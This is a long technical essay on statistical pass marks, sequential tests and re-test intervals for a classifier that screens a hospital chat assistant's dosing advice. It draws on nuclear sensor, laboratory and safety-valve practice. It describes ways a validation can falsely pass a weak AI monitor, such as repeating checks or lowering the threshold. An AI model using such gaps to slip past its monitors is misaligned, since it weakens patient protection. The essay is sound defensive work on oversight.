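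*Operational Guidelines for Use of Radiation Portal Monitors in Nuclear Facilities* has a similar table for radiation portals, which scan people and vehicles for nuclear material. To show a 90% detection probability at 95% confidence, a portal needs 30 detections in 30 trials, 49 in 50, 58 in 60 or 95 in 100. The table uses the Wilson interval, so the true chance of a false pass is only roughly 5%, ranging from 3.4% for 49 out of 50 to 5.8% for 95 out of 100.

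The portal guidelines also suggest that an operator can reduce the number of trials by testing with a source so weak that a 50% detection probability is acceptable. The pass mark is then 8 detections in 10 trials or 14 in 20. This works for radiation because physics relates the signal from a weak source to the signal from a strong one. The hospitals can't infer the detection rate on ordinary messages from the rate on hard ones, because a classifier that catches half of a set of very subtle dosing errors may still have lost the ability to catch an obvious one in a new format.

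Makers of medical devices call the zero-miss formula the success-run theorem. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) describes its use in validating automated visual inspection of the highest-risk devices, such as stents and pacemakers. High-risk inspections typically use 95% confidence and 99% reliability, where reliability corresponds to the detection rate, and this requires testing 299 defective units with no misses. The paper cites an industry practice of making 25% to 50% of a validation sample defective, so the whole sample would be about 600 to 1,200 units. Plans that allow misses typically need much larger samples, according to the paper.

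The 95% confidence level is how often the validation rejects an inspection at the limit, not how often it passes a good one. An inspection that detects exactly 99% of defects passes only 5% of the time, and one that detects 99.9% still fails about one validation in four. The formula therefore doesn't support Zanon Diaz and colleagues' explanation that 95% of repeated validations would correctly confirm the method's performance.

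These fields use the same method and 95% confidence, but they provide only weak evidence for any particular limit. The 90% limit for a fence and the 99% limit for pacemakers presumably reflect how serious a miss would be in each case, and according to Zanon Diaz and colleagues the EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold. The hospitals have to choose their own limit based on how many missed messages a month they could defend.

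### Extending a check after a miss

Under the NRC guide, if a segment misses one of the 30 attempts, staff inspect the system. If they find a fault, they repair it and make 30 new attempts. If they find nothing, they make ten more attempts, and the segment passes with 39 detections out of 40. The guide's table also lists 48 out of 50, which implies a second extension of ten attempts.

The extensions let more bad systems through. For a system that detects exactly 90%:

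- The chance of 30 out of 30 is 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%.
- The chance of one miss in the first 30 and none in the next ten is 14.1% × 34.9%, or 4.9%.
- The chance of two misses in the first 40, in a way that did not already lead to a pass, and none in the last ten is 4.7%.

| Stage | A system that detects 90% has passed | A system that detects 98% has passed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 out of 30 | 4.2% | 55% |
| 39 out of 40 | 9.2% | 82% |
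| 48 out of 50 | 13.8% | 93% |

With both extensions, the confidence level is about 86%, below the guide's 95% target. The figures are a worst case because they assume that staff never find a fault. But the limits would be too loose even without the extra chances. If staff planned 50 attempts from the start and accepted 48 detections, instead of the 49 that the portal table requires, a system that detects 90% of attempts would pass 11.2% of the time.

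The rule's advantage is that it needs fewer attempts. It passes a good system 93% of the time, after about 36 attempts on average. A fixed plan needs 76 attempts, with three misses allowed, to give a good system the same chance, but it keeps the false pass rate below 5%. A guard who has to crawl across a detection zone for each attempt may reasonably prefer the rule with extensions, but a hospital that sends its test messages by software has less reason to.

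Giving a monitor another chance only after it fails raises the false pass rate. If a hospital re-tests with 30 new messages after each failure, a classifier at the limit passes 4.2% of the time with no repeats allowed, 8.3% with one and 12.2% with two. The increase is much larger with the ten-message check, where a single repeat raises the false pass rate from 35% to 58%. Anyone who repeats a check until the monitor passes will eventually pass any monitor that has some chance of catching every case.

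A new check after a real repair is different, because the earlier failure described a system that no longer exists. With an AI monitor, though, it is hard to tell whether anything needed repair. A technician can see that a microwave sensor is misaligned, but an engineer inspecting a classifier will often find its software running normally even when its detection rate has dropped. Finding no fault is therefore much weaker evidence with a classifier than with a fence sensor, and the hospital should count the original misses unless someone can name what changed. If it wants to be able to add messages after a close result, it should use a sequential test, which sets the limits for every stage in advance to keep the overall false pass rate within bounds.

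### A matching limit on false alarms

The pass mark needs to limit both misses and false alarms, and the classifier has to meet both limits at the same threshold. A classifier that flagged every message would pass any check that counts only misses. Engineers could also get a failing classifier to pass such a check by lowering its threshold until it produced more alerts than staff could handle.

The NRC guide sets a design goal of no more than one false alarm and one nuisance alarm per zone per day. It defines a false alarm as one with no apparent cause and a nuisance alarm as one with a known but harmless cause, such as an animal. Because nuisance alarms depend heavily on location, the 1997 edition recommends collecting data for a year after installation and then setting limits for each site.

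This half of the check is easier for the hospitals because safe messages are plentiful and staff already judge every flag, so they know the number of false alarms each month without drawing a sample. If a classifier normally flags 1% of safe messages, it raises about 500 false alarms a month, and that figure rarely varies by more than about 45 through chance alone. A limit of 600 would leave room for ordinary variation, although batches of similar messages can make the count vary more. The limit should ultimately depend on how many flags staff can review carefully.

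If nobody judges whether alarms in normal service are false, the operator needs a separate test of the false alarm rate. The portal guidelines give a hypothetical specification of fewer than one false alarm in 1,000 passages. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 2,995 passages without an alarm. The guidelines describe a device that simulates a passage by blocking a sensor for four seconds and then waits ten seconds, so it could finish the test in just under 12 hours. They put this test after the sensitivity test because a poor sensitivity result may lead staff to change the settings, which would alter the false alarm rate.

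### Separate pass marks for subgroups

An overall pass can hide a serious weakness in one group of cases. If 10% of the unsafe messages are in Spanish and the classifier catches 50% of those and 98% of the rest, its overall detection rate is 93.2%. That is above the hospitals' limit, even though the classifier misses half of the unsafe messages written for patients who read the assistant's advice in Spanish.

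A hospital that wants to show a 90% detection rate in Spanish needs to check at least 29 Spanish messages separately. An overall sample of 61 that mirrored real traffic would include six. *SafeRestore* had the same problem. The study had well over 100 images for its main measures, but one measure could use only clean images, and the filters accepted between 10 and 13 of those. The target for that measure was an error rate of at most 15%, which takes at least 19 images to show even with no errors, so the study reports the result without certifying it.

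Separate pass marks also make false failures more likely. With four groups, 29 messages in each and no misses allowed, a classifier that detects 98% in every group passes all four checks less than 10% of the time. With 89 messages and four allowed misses per group, it passes 87% of the time, but the hospital needs 356 messages in total. A separate pass mark is justified only for groups where a failure specific to that group is plausible and would do serious harm.

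How strict each group's check must be depends on what the hospital does with the results. If the classifier stays in service only when every group passes, 95% confidence per group is enough, because a classifier that is bad in Spanish has at most a 5% chance of passing the Spanish check, and so at most a 5% chance of passing overall. If the hospital instead keeps the classifier running for whichever groups pass, each bad group adds another chance of wrongly approving it. With four bad groups, the chance that at least one passes can reach 19%.

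*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) covers a similar case, in which each type of critical error has its own limit. When all the confidence bounds must hold at once, it suggests a Bonferroni allocation, which divides the permitted chance of error among them. With four groups, each would get 1.25% instead of 5%, and the zero-miss check would need 42 messages per group instead of 29.

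### Near-duplicate test cases

All these calculations assume that the test cases are independent. Suppose a pharmacist invents 12 dosing errors and words each in five ways, making 60 messages. If the classifier catches all 60, the zero-miss formula suggests a detection rate above 95%. But if it tends to catch either all five versions of an error or none, the check has in effect tested only 12 cases, and 12 out of 12 supports a lower bound of only 78%. A classifier with a true detection rate of 90% would then pass 28% of the time, rather than the 0.2% expected with 60 independent cases.

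Most real sets lie between these extremes. A standard approximation for the effective number of cases is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions of each error and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's results on versions of the same error. With 60 messages in groups of five, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the effective number to 20.

Duplicates also arise easily in other kinds of monitoring. Consecutive video frames from a rail yard show nearly the same scene, so 1,000 frames of one intruder are closer to one test case than to 1,000. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on object detection by laser scanner, applies the zero-miss formula to independent units instead of raw images. A unit can be a single frame or a whole recorded sequence, depending on which the test treats as an independent draw. If the unit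 is a sequence, showing an error rate below 10% takes at least 29 error-free sequences, however many frames they contain.

Correcting for duplicates afterwards is difficult in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with several questions about each text and found that the usual error bars were wrong, even after the standard adjustment for grouped questions. It is easier to avoid the problem by testing one randomly chosen wording of each error and using the pharmacist's time to invent more errors.

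The 20 hospitals have the same problem on a larger scale if they share one set of messages. Sending 89 messages to each hospital produces 1,780 results but only 89 independent cases, because identical classifiers give a message the same score. If the set is unusually hard, all 20 will fail. However, the shared set is very good at revealing local faults. If 19 hospitals flag a message and one doesn't, the most likely cause is that one hospital's threshold, data feed or software version.

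## Judging a monitor from many small checks

A hospital could send one new test message every day instead of seeding 89 once a quarter. This would take almost the same amount of work, and a sudden failure could show up within days. But staff will want to check the running total along the way, and the pass marks for a single check don't account for these repeated looks.

### Why a running total breaks the confidence level

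Suppose a hospital keeps adding messages and passes the classifier as soon as its total meets any of the five pass marks worked out for single checks (29 messages with no misses, 46 with one, and so on up to 89 with four). A classifier with a 90% detection rate would pass at most 5% of the time if the hospital used only one of these marks. With all five, it passes 11.5% of the time, because each further check gives it another chance to pass by luck. It passes at the first mark 4.7% of the time, and at the next four 2.5%, 1.8%, 1.3% and 1.2% of the time.

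The same thing happens when staff look for evidence that something is wrong. Website companies had this problem with A/B tests, which compare two versions of a page on live visitors. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari and Pekelis (2015) call ordinary p-values and confidence intervals "wholly unreliable" if users act on them while continuously watching the results. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. According to *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016), the false alarm rate climbs toward 100% as the test goes on if someone checks the p-value repeatedly and stops when it drops below 5%.

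*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated repeated testing in surveys where the true effect was zero. The simulation calculated a p-value after every ten respondents from 100 to 2,500, for 241 tests in all. The ordinary method's false positive rate was far above the nominal 5%, while the rate for a method designed for repeated testing stayed below 5%.

### Wald's sequential test

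Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, lets staff look after every message. They choose two detection rates to tell apart, here 98% and 90%, and keep a score. Each result adds the logarithm of how likely it is at 90% divided by how likely it is at 98%:

- a detection adds ln(0.90/0.98) = −0.085
- a miss adds ln(0.10/0.02) = +1.609

With a 5% chance of wrongly passing the classifier and a 5% chance of wrongly failing it, the limits are ±ln(0.95/0.05), or ±2.944. The classifier passes when the score falls to −2.944 and fails when it rises to +2.944. While the score is between these limits, the hospital sends another message.

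It takes 35 straight detections to pass (2.944/0.085 = 34.6), and each miss costs about 19 more (1.609/0.085). Staff can therefore replace the logarithms with a short table:

| Misses so far | Passes at message | Fails if the latest miss came no later than message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | – |
| 1 | 55 | – |
| 2 | 75 | 5 |
| 3 | 95 | 25 |
| 4 | 115 | 45 |

Wald's limits are slightly cautious because the score usually jumps past them instead of landing on them exactly. The exact results are:

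| True detection rate | Chance of passing | Average number of messages |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 97% | 55 |
| 95% | 54% | 77 |
| 90% | 4.9% | 38 |
| 80% | under 0.1% | 14 |

These chances of passing are almost the same as for the fixed check with 89 messages and four allowed misses, but the sequential test needs fewer messages on average at every rate. However, it has no fixed end, and about one in ten classifiers that detect 95% would still have no result after 150 messages. The hospital can set a cap in advance and count an undecided test as a failure, which doesn't increase the chance of a false pass.

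### The plan for pipe shock absorbers at LaSalle

In 1981, Commonwealth Edison proposed using Wald's plan for snubbers at its LaSalle nuclear station in Illinois. Snubbers are shock absorbers that let a pipe expand slowly but hold it during a sudden movement such as an earthquake. Bournia (1981), in *Review of a Draft on Snubber's Technical Specification Visual Inspection*, forwarded the company's draft to NRC reviewers. Each of the station's two units had about 1,500 snubbers, and the rules called for about 95% confidence that at least 90% of them worked.

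The company treated 10% defective as unacceptable and 5% as acceptable, with a 5% chance of error each way. After n tests, staff could stop if the number of failed snubbers was no more than

0.0724n − 3.935

This first reaches zero at 55 tests, and each failed snubber adds about 14 more tests. The plan could require a lot of testing because the gap between 5% and 10% is narrow. If exactly 5% of the snubbers were defective, staff would test about 176 on average before they could stop.

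Commonwealth Edison left out the limit for failing because it had already promised to test and repair every snubber in a group that didn't pass, and wrongly failing a good group would have reduced operating time and exposed workers to radiation. It calculated that leaving out the limit would lower the confidence level by only 0.115 percentage points. The calculation is rough, but the conclusion is sound, because a group with 10% defective snubbers has at most a 1 in 19 chance (5.3%) of ever reaching the pass line, however long testing continues.

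The hospitals shouldn't copy this part of the plan. At LaSalle, testing had to end when staff ran out of snubbers to test, and by then they would have repaired the defective ones. A hospital never runs out of test messages, so without a limit for failing, it could keep a bad classifier in service for months while still testing it.

### Cumulative sum charts

Wald's test assumes that the detection rate stays the same throughout. If a hospital ignored the limits and kept adding to the score, a year of daily messages at a 98% detection rate would bring it down to about −19. If the classifier's detection rate then dropped to 80%, the score would take about 85 more messages to reach +2.944, because it would start so far below zero.

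A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by never letting the score go below zero. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control. In round numbers, a miss adds 19 points and a detection takes away one:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + 19 for a miss, or − 1 for a detection)

The hospital chooses the score at which the chart raises an alarm. At 50 points, it does so after three misses within 10 messages, four within 30, five within 50, and so on. Starting from zero, the average number of messages before an alarm is:

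| True detection rate | Messages before an alarm | Time at one message a day |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2,100 | almost 6 years |
| 95% | 170 | 5½ months |
| 90% | 45 | 6½ weeks |
| 80% | 17 | 2½ weeks |

In the 20 hospitals, this gives three or four false alarms a year, compared with about three for a quarterly check of 89 messages. After a fall to 80%, the next quarterly check would be six or seven weeks away on average, but the chart would detect the fall in two and a half. The chart is hardly any faster than the quarterly check at detecting a fall to 90%. Lowering the alarm level would detect both falls sooner but cause more false alarms.

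A classifier that has slipped to 95% is still acceptable, but the chart, unlike a pass mark, will eventually raise an alarm for it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between testing whether performance has fallen by more than a set amount since launch and testing whether it is below a set minimum. A hospital could use the chart for the first test and follow each alarm with a full check against the 90% limit.

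Dolin and colleagues also cite earlier work that used CUSUM charts to track changes in the inputs of medical AI. Tracking inputs takes less work because nobody has to determine the right answers, but the charts can flag a change that causes no extra misses, or fail to flag a rise in misses when the inputs look the same.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a way to check Llama-Guard-3, an AI monitor that labels chat messages safe or unsafe. They trained a small model to estimate, from the monitor's internal state, the chance that each label was wrong. A sequential test then raised an alarm if doubtful labels stayed more frequent than usual. After 2,000 ordinary items, they mixed in a kind of harmful content that was absent from the small model's training data, increasing its share steadily from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 items.

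The test raised an alarm in all 100 runs, ten for each of ten kinds of content. At the first alarm, the new kind of content made up a median of 11.5% of items. By then, about 7,300 items had passed since the increase began, including about 420 of the new kind. The method needs no human labels while it runs, but it does need access to the monitor's internals, which a hospital using a supplier's classifier may not have. Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that it can overlook a decline that leaves the number of doubtful labels unchanged. Testing with seeded cases doesn't depend on the monitor showing doubt.

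### Anytime-valid tests

Anytime-valid tests keep their error limit no matter when staff look at the results or why they stop. Staff can think of such a test as a series of fair bets. The hospital starts with 1 unit of play money and bets against the claim that the classifier detects no more than 90%. Each detection multiplies its money by 0.98/0.90 = 1.089, and each miss multiplies it by 0.02/0.10 = 0.2.

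If the classifier detects exactly 90%, the expected multiplier is 0.9 × 1.089 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, so the hospital can't expect to gain. At lower rates it can expect to lose. In either case, the chance that its money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long it plays. Statisticians call the amount of money an e-value. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that an e-value has an expected value of at most 1 if the claim being tested is true, and that a test at error level α rejects the claim when the e-value exceeds 1/α.

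It takes 36 straight detections to reach 20, only one more than in Wald's test, and each miss again requires about 19 more detections. In return, the hospital can pause and resume the test, or change the size of its bets before each new message.

It can even choose the next message in light of earlier results, for example by sending more messages about children's doses after one is missed. But results from messages chosen this way don't estimate the average detection rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether the system has a weak spot, defined as a group that makes up at least 5% of all cases and on which performance is below a set threshold.

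They tried this on a language-model system that extracts facts such as housing problems and drug use from clinical notes. People had labeled 81 notes in 28 categories, giving 2,268 answers to compare. The system's answers matched theirs 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% of the time in individual categories. With the threshold at 83%, an automatic auditor chose each new case based on the earlier results. It learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given a list of them.

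In a separate simulation, an auditor that already knew the weak spot could prove it with about 15 to 25 cases. Zhou and colleagues warn that a pass means little if the auditor is poor at finding weak spots.

Anytime-valid tests can also combine results from several hospitals. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* points out that the average of several e-values is itself a valid e-value, even when they are related. This suits the 20 hospitals, which may use the same test messages. But averaging can hide a fault at one hospital. To test the claim that every classifier still meets the limit, the hospitals would bet on misses. If 19 of them had almost no money left, the remaining one would need about 400 units to bring the average to 20. Each hospital should therefore also keep its own score.

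A single bet that starts at launch has the same weakness as Wald's running score, because a long good period uses up the money for betting on a decline. Zhou and colleagues therefore split the stake among bets that start at different times, so that some have lost little money when performance drops. The total chance of a false alarm stays at 5%, whereas a CUSUM chart will eventually raise one. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) also uses restarts to monitor models that predict which borrowers will default.

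### One hard test a week

The weekly option in the NRC draft guide is a simple way to accumulate small checks. The pass mark is 50 detections in 52 difficult attempts, and after three misses staff discard the accumulated results and start again. They must still run the separate performance test after a repair or a period out of service.

A sensor that detects 90% of attempts passes in 9.7% of years, nearly twice as often as a 5% limit would allow. A sensor that detects 98% of attempts passes in 91% of years. Requiring 51 detections would reduce the 90% sensor's pass rate to 2.8% of years, but the 98% sensor would then pass in only 72%.

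Under the guide, testing must also never end on a miss. Without this rule, a sensor that worked perfectly for 50 weeks and then stopped working would pass with two misses.

If the sensor's detection rate drops to 50%, the third miss comes after 3/0.5 = 6 weeks on average, not counting any misses from before the drop. If it drops to 80%, the average is 15 weeks. A sensor that detects 98% for nine months and 80% for the last three would still pass in about a third of years, because the nine good months add few misses to the year's total.

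For a hospital, one message a week is needlessly slow. Sending one a day would finish the 52 tests in less than two months and cut the six weeks to six days. Staff should also investigate each miss when it happens, since restarting the count doesn't repair anything.

### Pooling past checks with Bayesian statistics

Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine all past checks into one estimate. The hospital describes what it believes about the detection rate with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose average is a/(a + b). After d detections and m misses, the update is simple addition:

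Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + d, b + m)

A beta-binomial update can combine the results of several small checks. It can start from Beta(1, 1), which treats all detection rates as equally likely. Suppose a classifier catches 29 out of 30 messages in each of its first two checks and 28 out of 30 in the third. Adding the 86 detections and four misses to the starting values gives Beta(87, 5). The estimated detection rate is then 87/92, or 94.6%, and the chance that the true rate is below 90% is 4.4%. Based on the third check alone, that chance would be 39%.

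The result is the same whether the hospital planned three checks or stopped because it liked the total. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* notes that if the odds are K to 1 in favor of a conclusion, the chance that it is wrong is 1/(K + 1), so odds of 19 to 1 mean a 5% chance. But that chance is correct only if the starting belief was realistic, and it is an average over all the classifiers the hospital might have. It doesn't cap the rate of false passes for a classifier exactly at the limit. If the hospital started from Beta(1, 1), looked after every message and stopped as soon as the chance of a rate below 90% was under 5%, or only just above it, a 90% classifier would pass about 12% of the time within 88 messages. A hospital that wants a firm cap on false passes should use Wald's test or an anytime-valid test to decide, and use the pooled estimate to describe the classifier.

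Pooling also assumes that the detection rate has stayed the same. If the supplier released a new version of the chat assistant between the second and third checks, the hospital can multiply the earlier counts by a weight between 0 and 1 before adding the new ones. The earlier checks had 58 detections and two misses, so a weight of 0.5 counts them as 29 detections and one miss.

| Weight of the first two checks | Distribution | Estimated detection rate | Chance that it is below 90% |
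|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(87, 5) | 94.6% | 4% |
| 0.5 | Beta(58, 4) | 93.5% | 13% |
| 0 | Beta(29, 3) | 90.6% | 39% |

To account for slow changes that nobody notices, the hospital could halve the weight of all earlier results at every new check. With 30 messages per check, all the results together would then never count for more than 60 messages.

The new results can also help determine how much weight to give the earlier ones. If the old detection rate still applies, the probability of exactly 28 detections out of 30, based on the first two checks, is 20%. If the release changed the rate and every value is equally likely, the probability is 1/31, or 3.2%. A hospital that considered both explanations equally likely beforehand would now put the chance that the rate did not change at 86%, and the chance that it is below 90% at 9%.

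The answer depends on those starting odds. Dolin and colleagues similarly object that Bayesian methods for finding when a change happened need well-calibrated starting beliefs, which are rarely available in medicine. The hospital should therefore choose the weight or the odds before it sees the new results. If a change could plausibly affect which messages the classifier misses, the safest choice is to give the older checks zero weight.

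## Setting the first re-test interval

A hospital with good test messages and a sensible pass mark still has to decide how often to run the check. Engineers make the same decision for fire detectors and emergency shutdown valves, which stand idle for months and can fail unnoticed. They work out the interval from how often the equipment fails and how much unprotected time they can accept.

### Half the failure rate times the interval

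Suppose a classifier works when a check ends, silent failures occur at a constant rate λ, and the next check comes after time τ. The probability that the classifier has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides on industrial safety systems, average this kind of probability over the whole interval. The average is also the share of time for which the equipment is out of action without anyone knowing. At a constant failure rate it is

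unprotected share = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ)

When λτ is small, this is very close to λτ/2. A failure occurs in a fraction λτ of the intervals, and on average it happens halfway through, so half of each of those intervals is lost on average.

In the invented hospitals, the failure rate λ is 0.5 a year. If a hospital accepts being unprotected 2% of the time, then 0.5 × τ/2 = 0.02, so the re-test interval τ is 0.08 years, or about 29 days.

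| Interval at λ = 0.5 a year | λτ | Unprotected share by the shortcut | Exact unprotected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.04 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 3 months | 0.125 | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| 1 year | 0.5 | 25% | 21% |
| 2 years | 1 | 50% | 37% |
| 4 years | 2 | 100% | 57% |

The shortcut always overstates the unprotected time, by about 3% when λτ is 0.1 and by much more for long intervals. An operator who uses it will test slightly too often, which is safer than testing too rarely.

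The assumptions behind both formulas matter more than the rounding. For example, both assume that failures are equally likely at any time. If most failures come with new releases of the chat assistant, checking just after each release would leave much less unprotected time than the formula predicts, and checking just before each release would leave much more.

The slides also recommend this measure for equipment that has to act less than once a year, but the classifier receives 40 unsafe messages a month. For the hospitals, 2% unprotected time means about 2% of unsafe messages reach a faulty classifier, provided they are no more frequent during a fault than at other times. A bad release of the assistant could break that condition by producing more unsafe advice and wording it in ways the classifier doesn't recognize.

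If a faulty monitor stays in service during repairs, it adds λ times the mean repair time to the share of time without protection. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a safety valve in a subsea well, with a failure rate of 8 per million hours, a test every six months and a one-month wait for a repair rig. Undiscovered failures leave the well unprotected 1.75% of the time, and the wait adds 0.58 percentage points. A hospital that needs two weeks to get a corrected classifier would add 1.9 percentage points, nearly doubling its unprotected time. It can avoid this by switching the assistant off until the repair is finished.

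Even a perfect check will usually find nothing. At 0.5 failures a year, a hospital that checks monthly would see about 23 clean checks, on average, before the first one that reveals a fault. A manager who cancels the checks after a clean year would be acting on very little evidence.

### Failures that the check cannot reveal

So far, we have assumed that every check reveals every failure. Real tests miss some failures because they can't fully reproduce the event the equipment is designed for. Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Chapter 4. Testing and Maintenance* that nobody wants to start a fire on an offshore platform to test the fire detectors.

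Engineers allow for this by giving the test a coverage C, the share of failures that it can reveal. The rest stay hidden until a more thorough examination, which comes after a longer interval T. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Chapter 11. Imperfect Proof-Testing*, add the two parts:

unprotected share ≈ C × λτ/2 + (1 − C) × λT/2

Suppose the monthly check can reveal 70% of silent failures, and the hospital does a full re-validation once a year, with new test messages and a large live-traffic sample. The unprotected time is then 9%, with 1.5% from failures that the monthly check can reveal and 7.5% from failures that it can't. The second group accounts for more than four-fifths of the total.

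| Regular check | Coverage | Full re-validation | Unprotected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 70% | Yearly | 9.0% |
| Weekly | 70% | Yearly | 7.8% |
| Monthly | 70% | Every 6 months | 5.2% |
| Monthly | 90% | Yearly | 4.4% |
| Weekly | 70% | Every 11 weeks | 1.9% |

Going from monthly to weekly checks more than quadruples the number of checks but removes only about one percentage point, whereas one extra re-validation a year removes almost four. A hospital whose regular check has low coverage should therefore use its next hour of expert time on new kinds of test message, or on an earlier re-validation, before shortening the interval.

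Operators of shutdown valves make the same trade-off. Closing a valve completely can stop production, so between full tests they move it 15% or 20% of the way. This reveals a stuck valve but can't prove that the valve would close completely. Some operators add these partial tests to improve safety, while others use them to justify fewer full tests. The second use is risky if operators are guessing what share of failures the partial tests catch, because an overestimate makes the longer interval between full tests look safer than it is.

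Rausand and Lundteigen estimate coverage by listing the kinds of failure, multiplying each kind's share of all failures by the chance that the test reveals it, and adding the results. For the hospital classifier, such an estimate could look like this, with invented figures:

| Kind of silent failure | Share of failures | Chance that the monthly check can reveal it | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
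| Somebody changed the threshold | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| A data feed broke or changed format | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| The assistant words its mistakes differently | 35% | 60% | 21% |
| Patients ask about drugs missing from the test set | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | | 70% |

The individual figures will be rough, but the list helps people see where coverage is missing. In this case, a few messages about newly approved drugs every month would raise coverage.

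Some failures may escape even the full re-validation. If none of the pharmacists knows that two drugs interact, they will label the assistant's bad advice as safe in every test set. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using PDS method* describes a method that accounts for such failures by adding a fixed probability, which shortening the test interval does not reduce.

### From unprotected time to missed messages

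A percentage of unprotected time is hard to judge on its own, but it converts easily into harm:

extra misses per year = dangerous cases per year × unprotected share × fall in the detection rate

A hospital has about 480 unsafe messages a year. With monthly checks that reveal every failure, 2.1% of these, or about ten, reach a faulty classifier. If the fault has lowered the detection rate from 98% to 60%, the classifier misses 3.8 more of those ten than it would have at launch, or 76 more a year across the 20 hospitals. If the monthly checks reveal only 70% of failures and a yearly re-validation finds the rest, the extra misses at one hospital rise to about 16 a year, more than the ten or so messages that a working classifier misses.

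The hospitals can also start from the harm they are willing to accept. *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory*, a review of testing practice, describes an index that divides the predicted probability of patient harm by the acceptable probability. The index should be no higher than 1. If a hospital accepts two extra misses a year from faults this large, and monthly checks would lead to a predicted 3.8, monthly checks give an index of 3.8/2 = 1.9. To bring the index down to 1, the interval must also be divided by 1.9, which makes it 16 days.

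### Counting cases instead of days

Clinical laboratories have worked on this question longer than AI developers have. They test their analyzers with control samples, which have known values and play the same role as seeded cases. US rules require at least two control samples a day for tests that report a number.

A daily rule treats busy and quiet laboratories alike. Parvin, Yundt-Pacheco and Williams, in *Frequency of QC Testing*, compare three laboratories in which a hidden fault makes 40% of results unreliable, starting midway between two checks:

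| Patient samples a day | Control checks a day | Samples between checks | Unreliable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | about 10 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | about 60 |
| 150 | 3 | 50 | about 10 |

The number of unreliable results depends on how many samples are processed between checks, rather than how much time passes. Large laboratories already take this into account. In CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, Paxton describes a Mayo Clinic laboratory that handles more than 600 samples an hour at busy times. It runs controls every two hours on high-volume tests and every eight hours on lower-volume, more robust ones.

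According to *Analytical Sigma metrics*, a review of quality tools for medical laboratories, laboratories long set the frequency by a rule of thumb such as once a day or once a shift. Curtis Parvin published a model based on patient numbers in 2008, but it remained mostly impractical until other researchers began turning it into simple charts in 2016. Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin (2025), in *The impact of QC frequency on patient results*, an article first printed in 2008, explain the model's central measure. It is the expected number of bad results that a laboratory reports because of an undetected fault:

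expected bad results = added chance that a result is bad × number of results reported during the fault

If the laboratory reports results immediately, the second factor for a fault that ruins every result is half the number of samples between checks. If it holds results until the next control passes, it catches large faults before reporting anything, so they do almost no harm. Very small faults also do little harm, because few results are far enough off to matter. The most harmful fault is a medium-sized one, and the laboratory spaces its checks so that even this fault causes fewer than one bad result on average.

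In one example, a laboratory that uses two control samples per check can run 57 patient samples between checks. After a modest reduction in the analyzer's random variation, the laboratory can run 394. The same fault is easier to detect on a more precise analyzer, and results can shift further before they become unacceptable.

*Risk-based redesign of internal quality control procedures for emergency immunoassays in clinical laboratories* (Xiao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied a simplified version of the model to five laboratories in Suining, China. This version grades each test by its sigma value, the number of standard deviations that fit between the test's typical bias and the largest acceptable error. A laboratory may run 1,000 patient samples between checks if the test is graded 6 or higher, but only 45 if it is graded below 4. Because the laboratories were small, these limits translated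 into intervals of two to 167 days.

An interval of 167 days would be based on only six samples a day, and even unused reagents can go bad. Xiao and colleagues also calculated a version with daily checks, the traditional minimum. They derived all the schedules from past records and did not test whether errors stayed within the target.

The target of one bad result also applies per fault, regardless of how often faults occur. *Don't rely solely on Sigma values to determine QC frequency* therefore argues that laboratories should consider how often a method goes out of control. Multiplying Parvin's measure by the fault rate λ accounts for this. If a check catches every fault, the result equals the yearly harm given by the formula for extra misses.

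The hospitals can't hold back messages, because patients expect an answer at once. To keep extra misses below one per fault after a fall to 60%, they would have to test about every 6,600 messages, or every four days. The looser 2% limit corresponds to one check per 48,000 messages, which is every 29 days at current use and would be every ten days if use of the assistant tripled.

A hospital with only 5,000 messages a month would take almost ten months to reach the same count. The interval therefore still needs a maximum in days, and the check should take place when the first of the two limits is reached.

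### Choosing the interval and the sample size together

A small check may overlook a fault and catch it only at the second or third attempt. Let π be the chance that one check catches a given fault. After the fault begins, the first check is half an interval away on average. It takes 1/π checks on average to catch the fault, so there are 1/π − 1 further intervals to wait:

mean delay = τ/2 + τ(1/π − 1) = τ(1/π − 1/2)

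If every check catches the fault, π is 1 and the delay is half an interval, as in Yundt-Pacheco and Parvin's example of immediate reporting. If π is 0.5, the delay is one and a half intervals. The formula assumes that the fault gets neither worse nor better and that each check uses new test messages, because a check that missed the fault would usually miss it again with the same messages.

The unprotected share is now λ times the mean delay, and this changes the first interval. For a 2% limit, the hospital needs

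τ = 0.02 / (λ(1/π − 1/2))

A check of 30 messages that allows two misses catches a fall to 90% only 59% of the time, so the hospital would have to run it every 12 days instead of every 29. A check of 89 messages that allows four misses catches the same fall 95% of the time, and the interval is 26 days.

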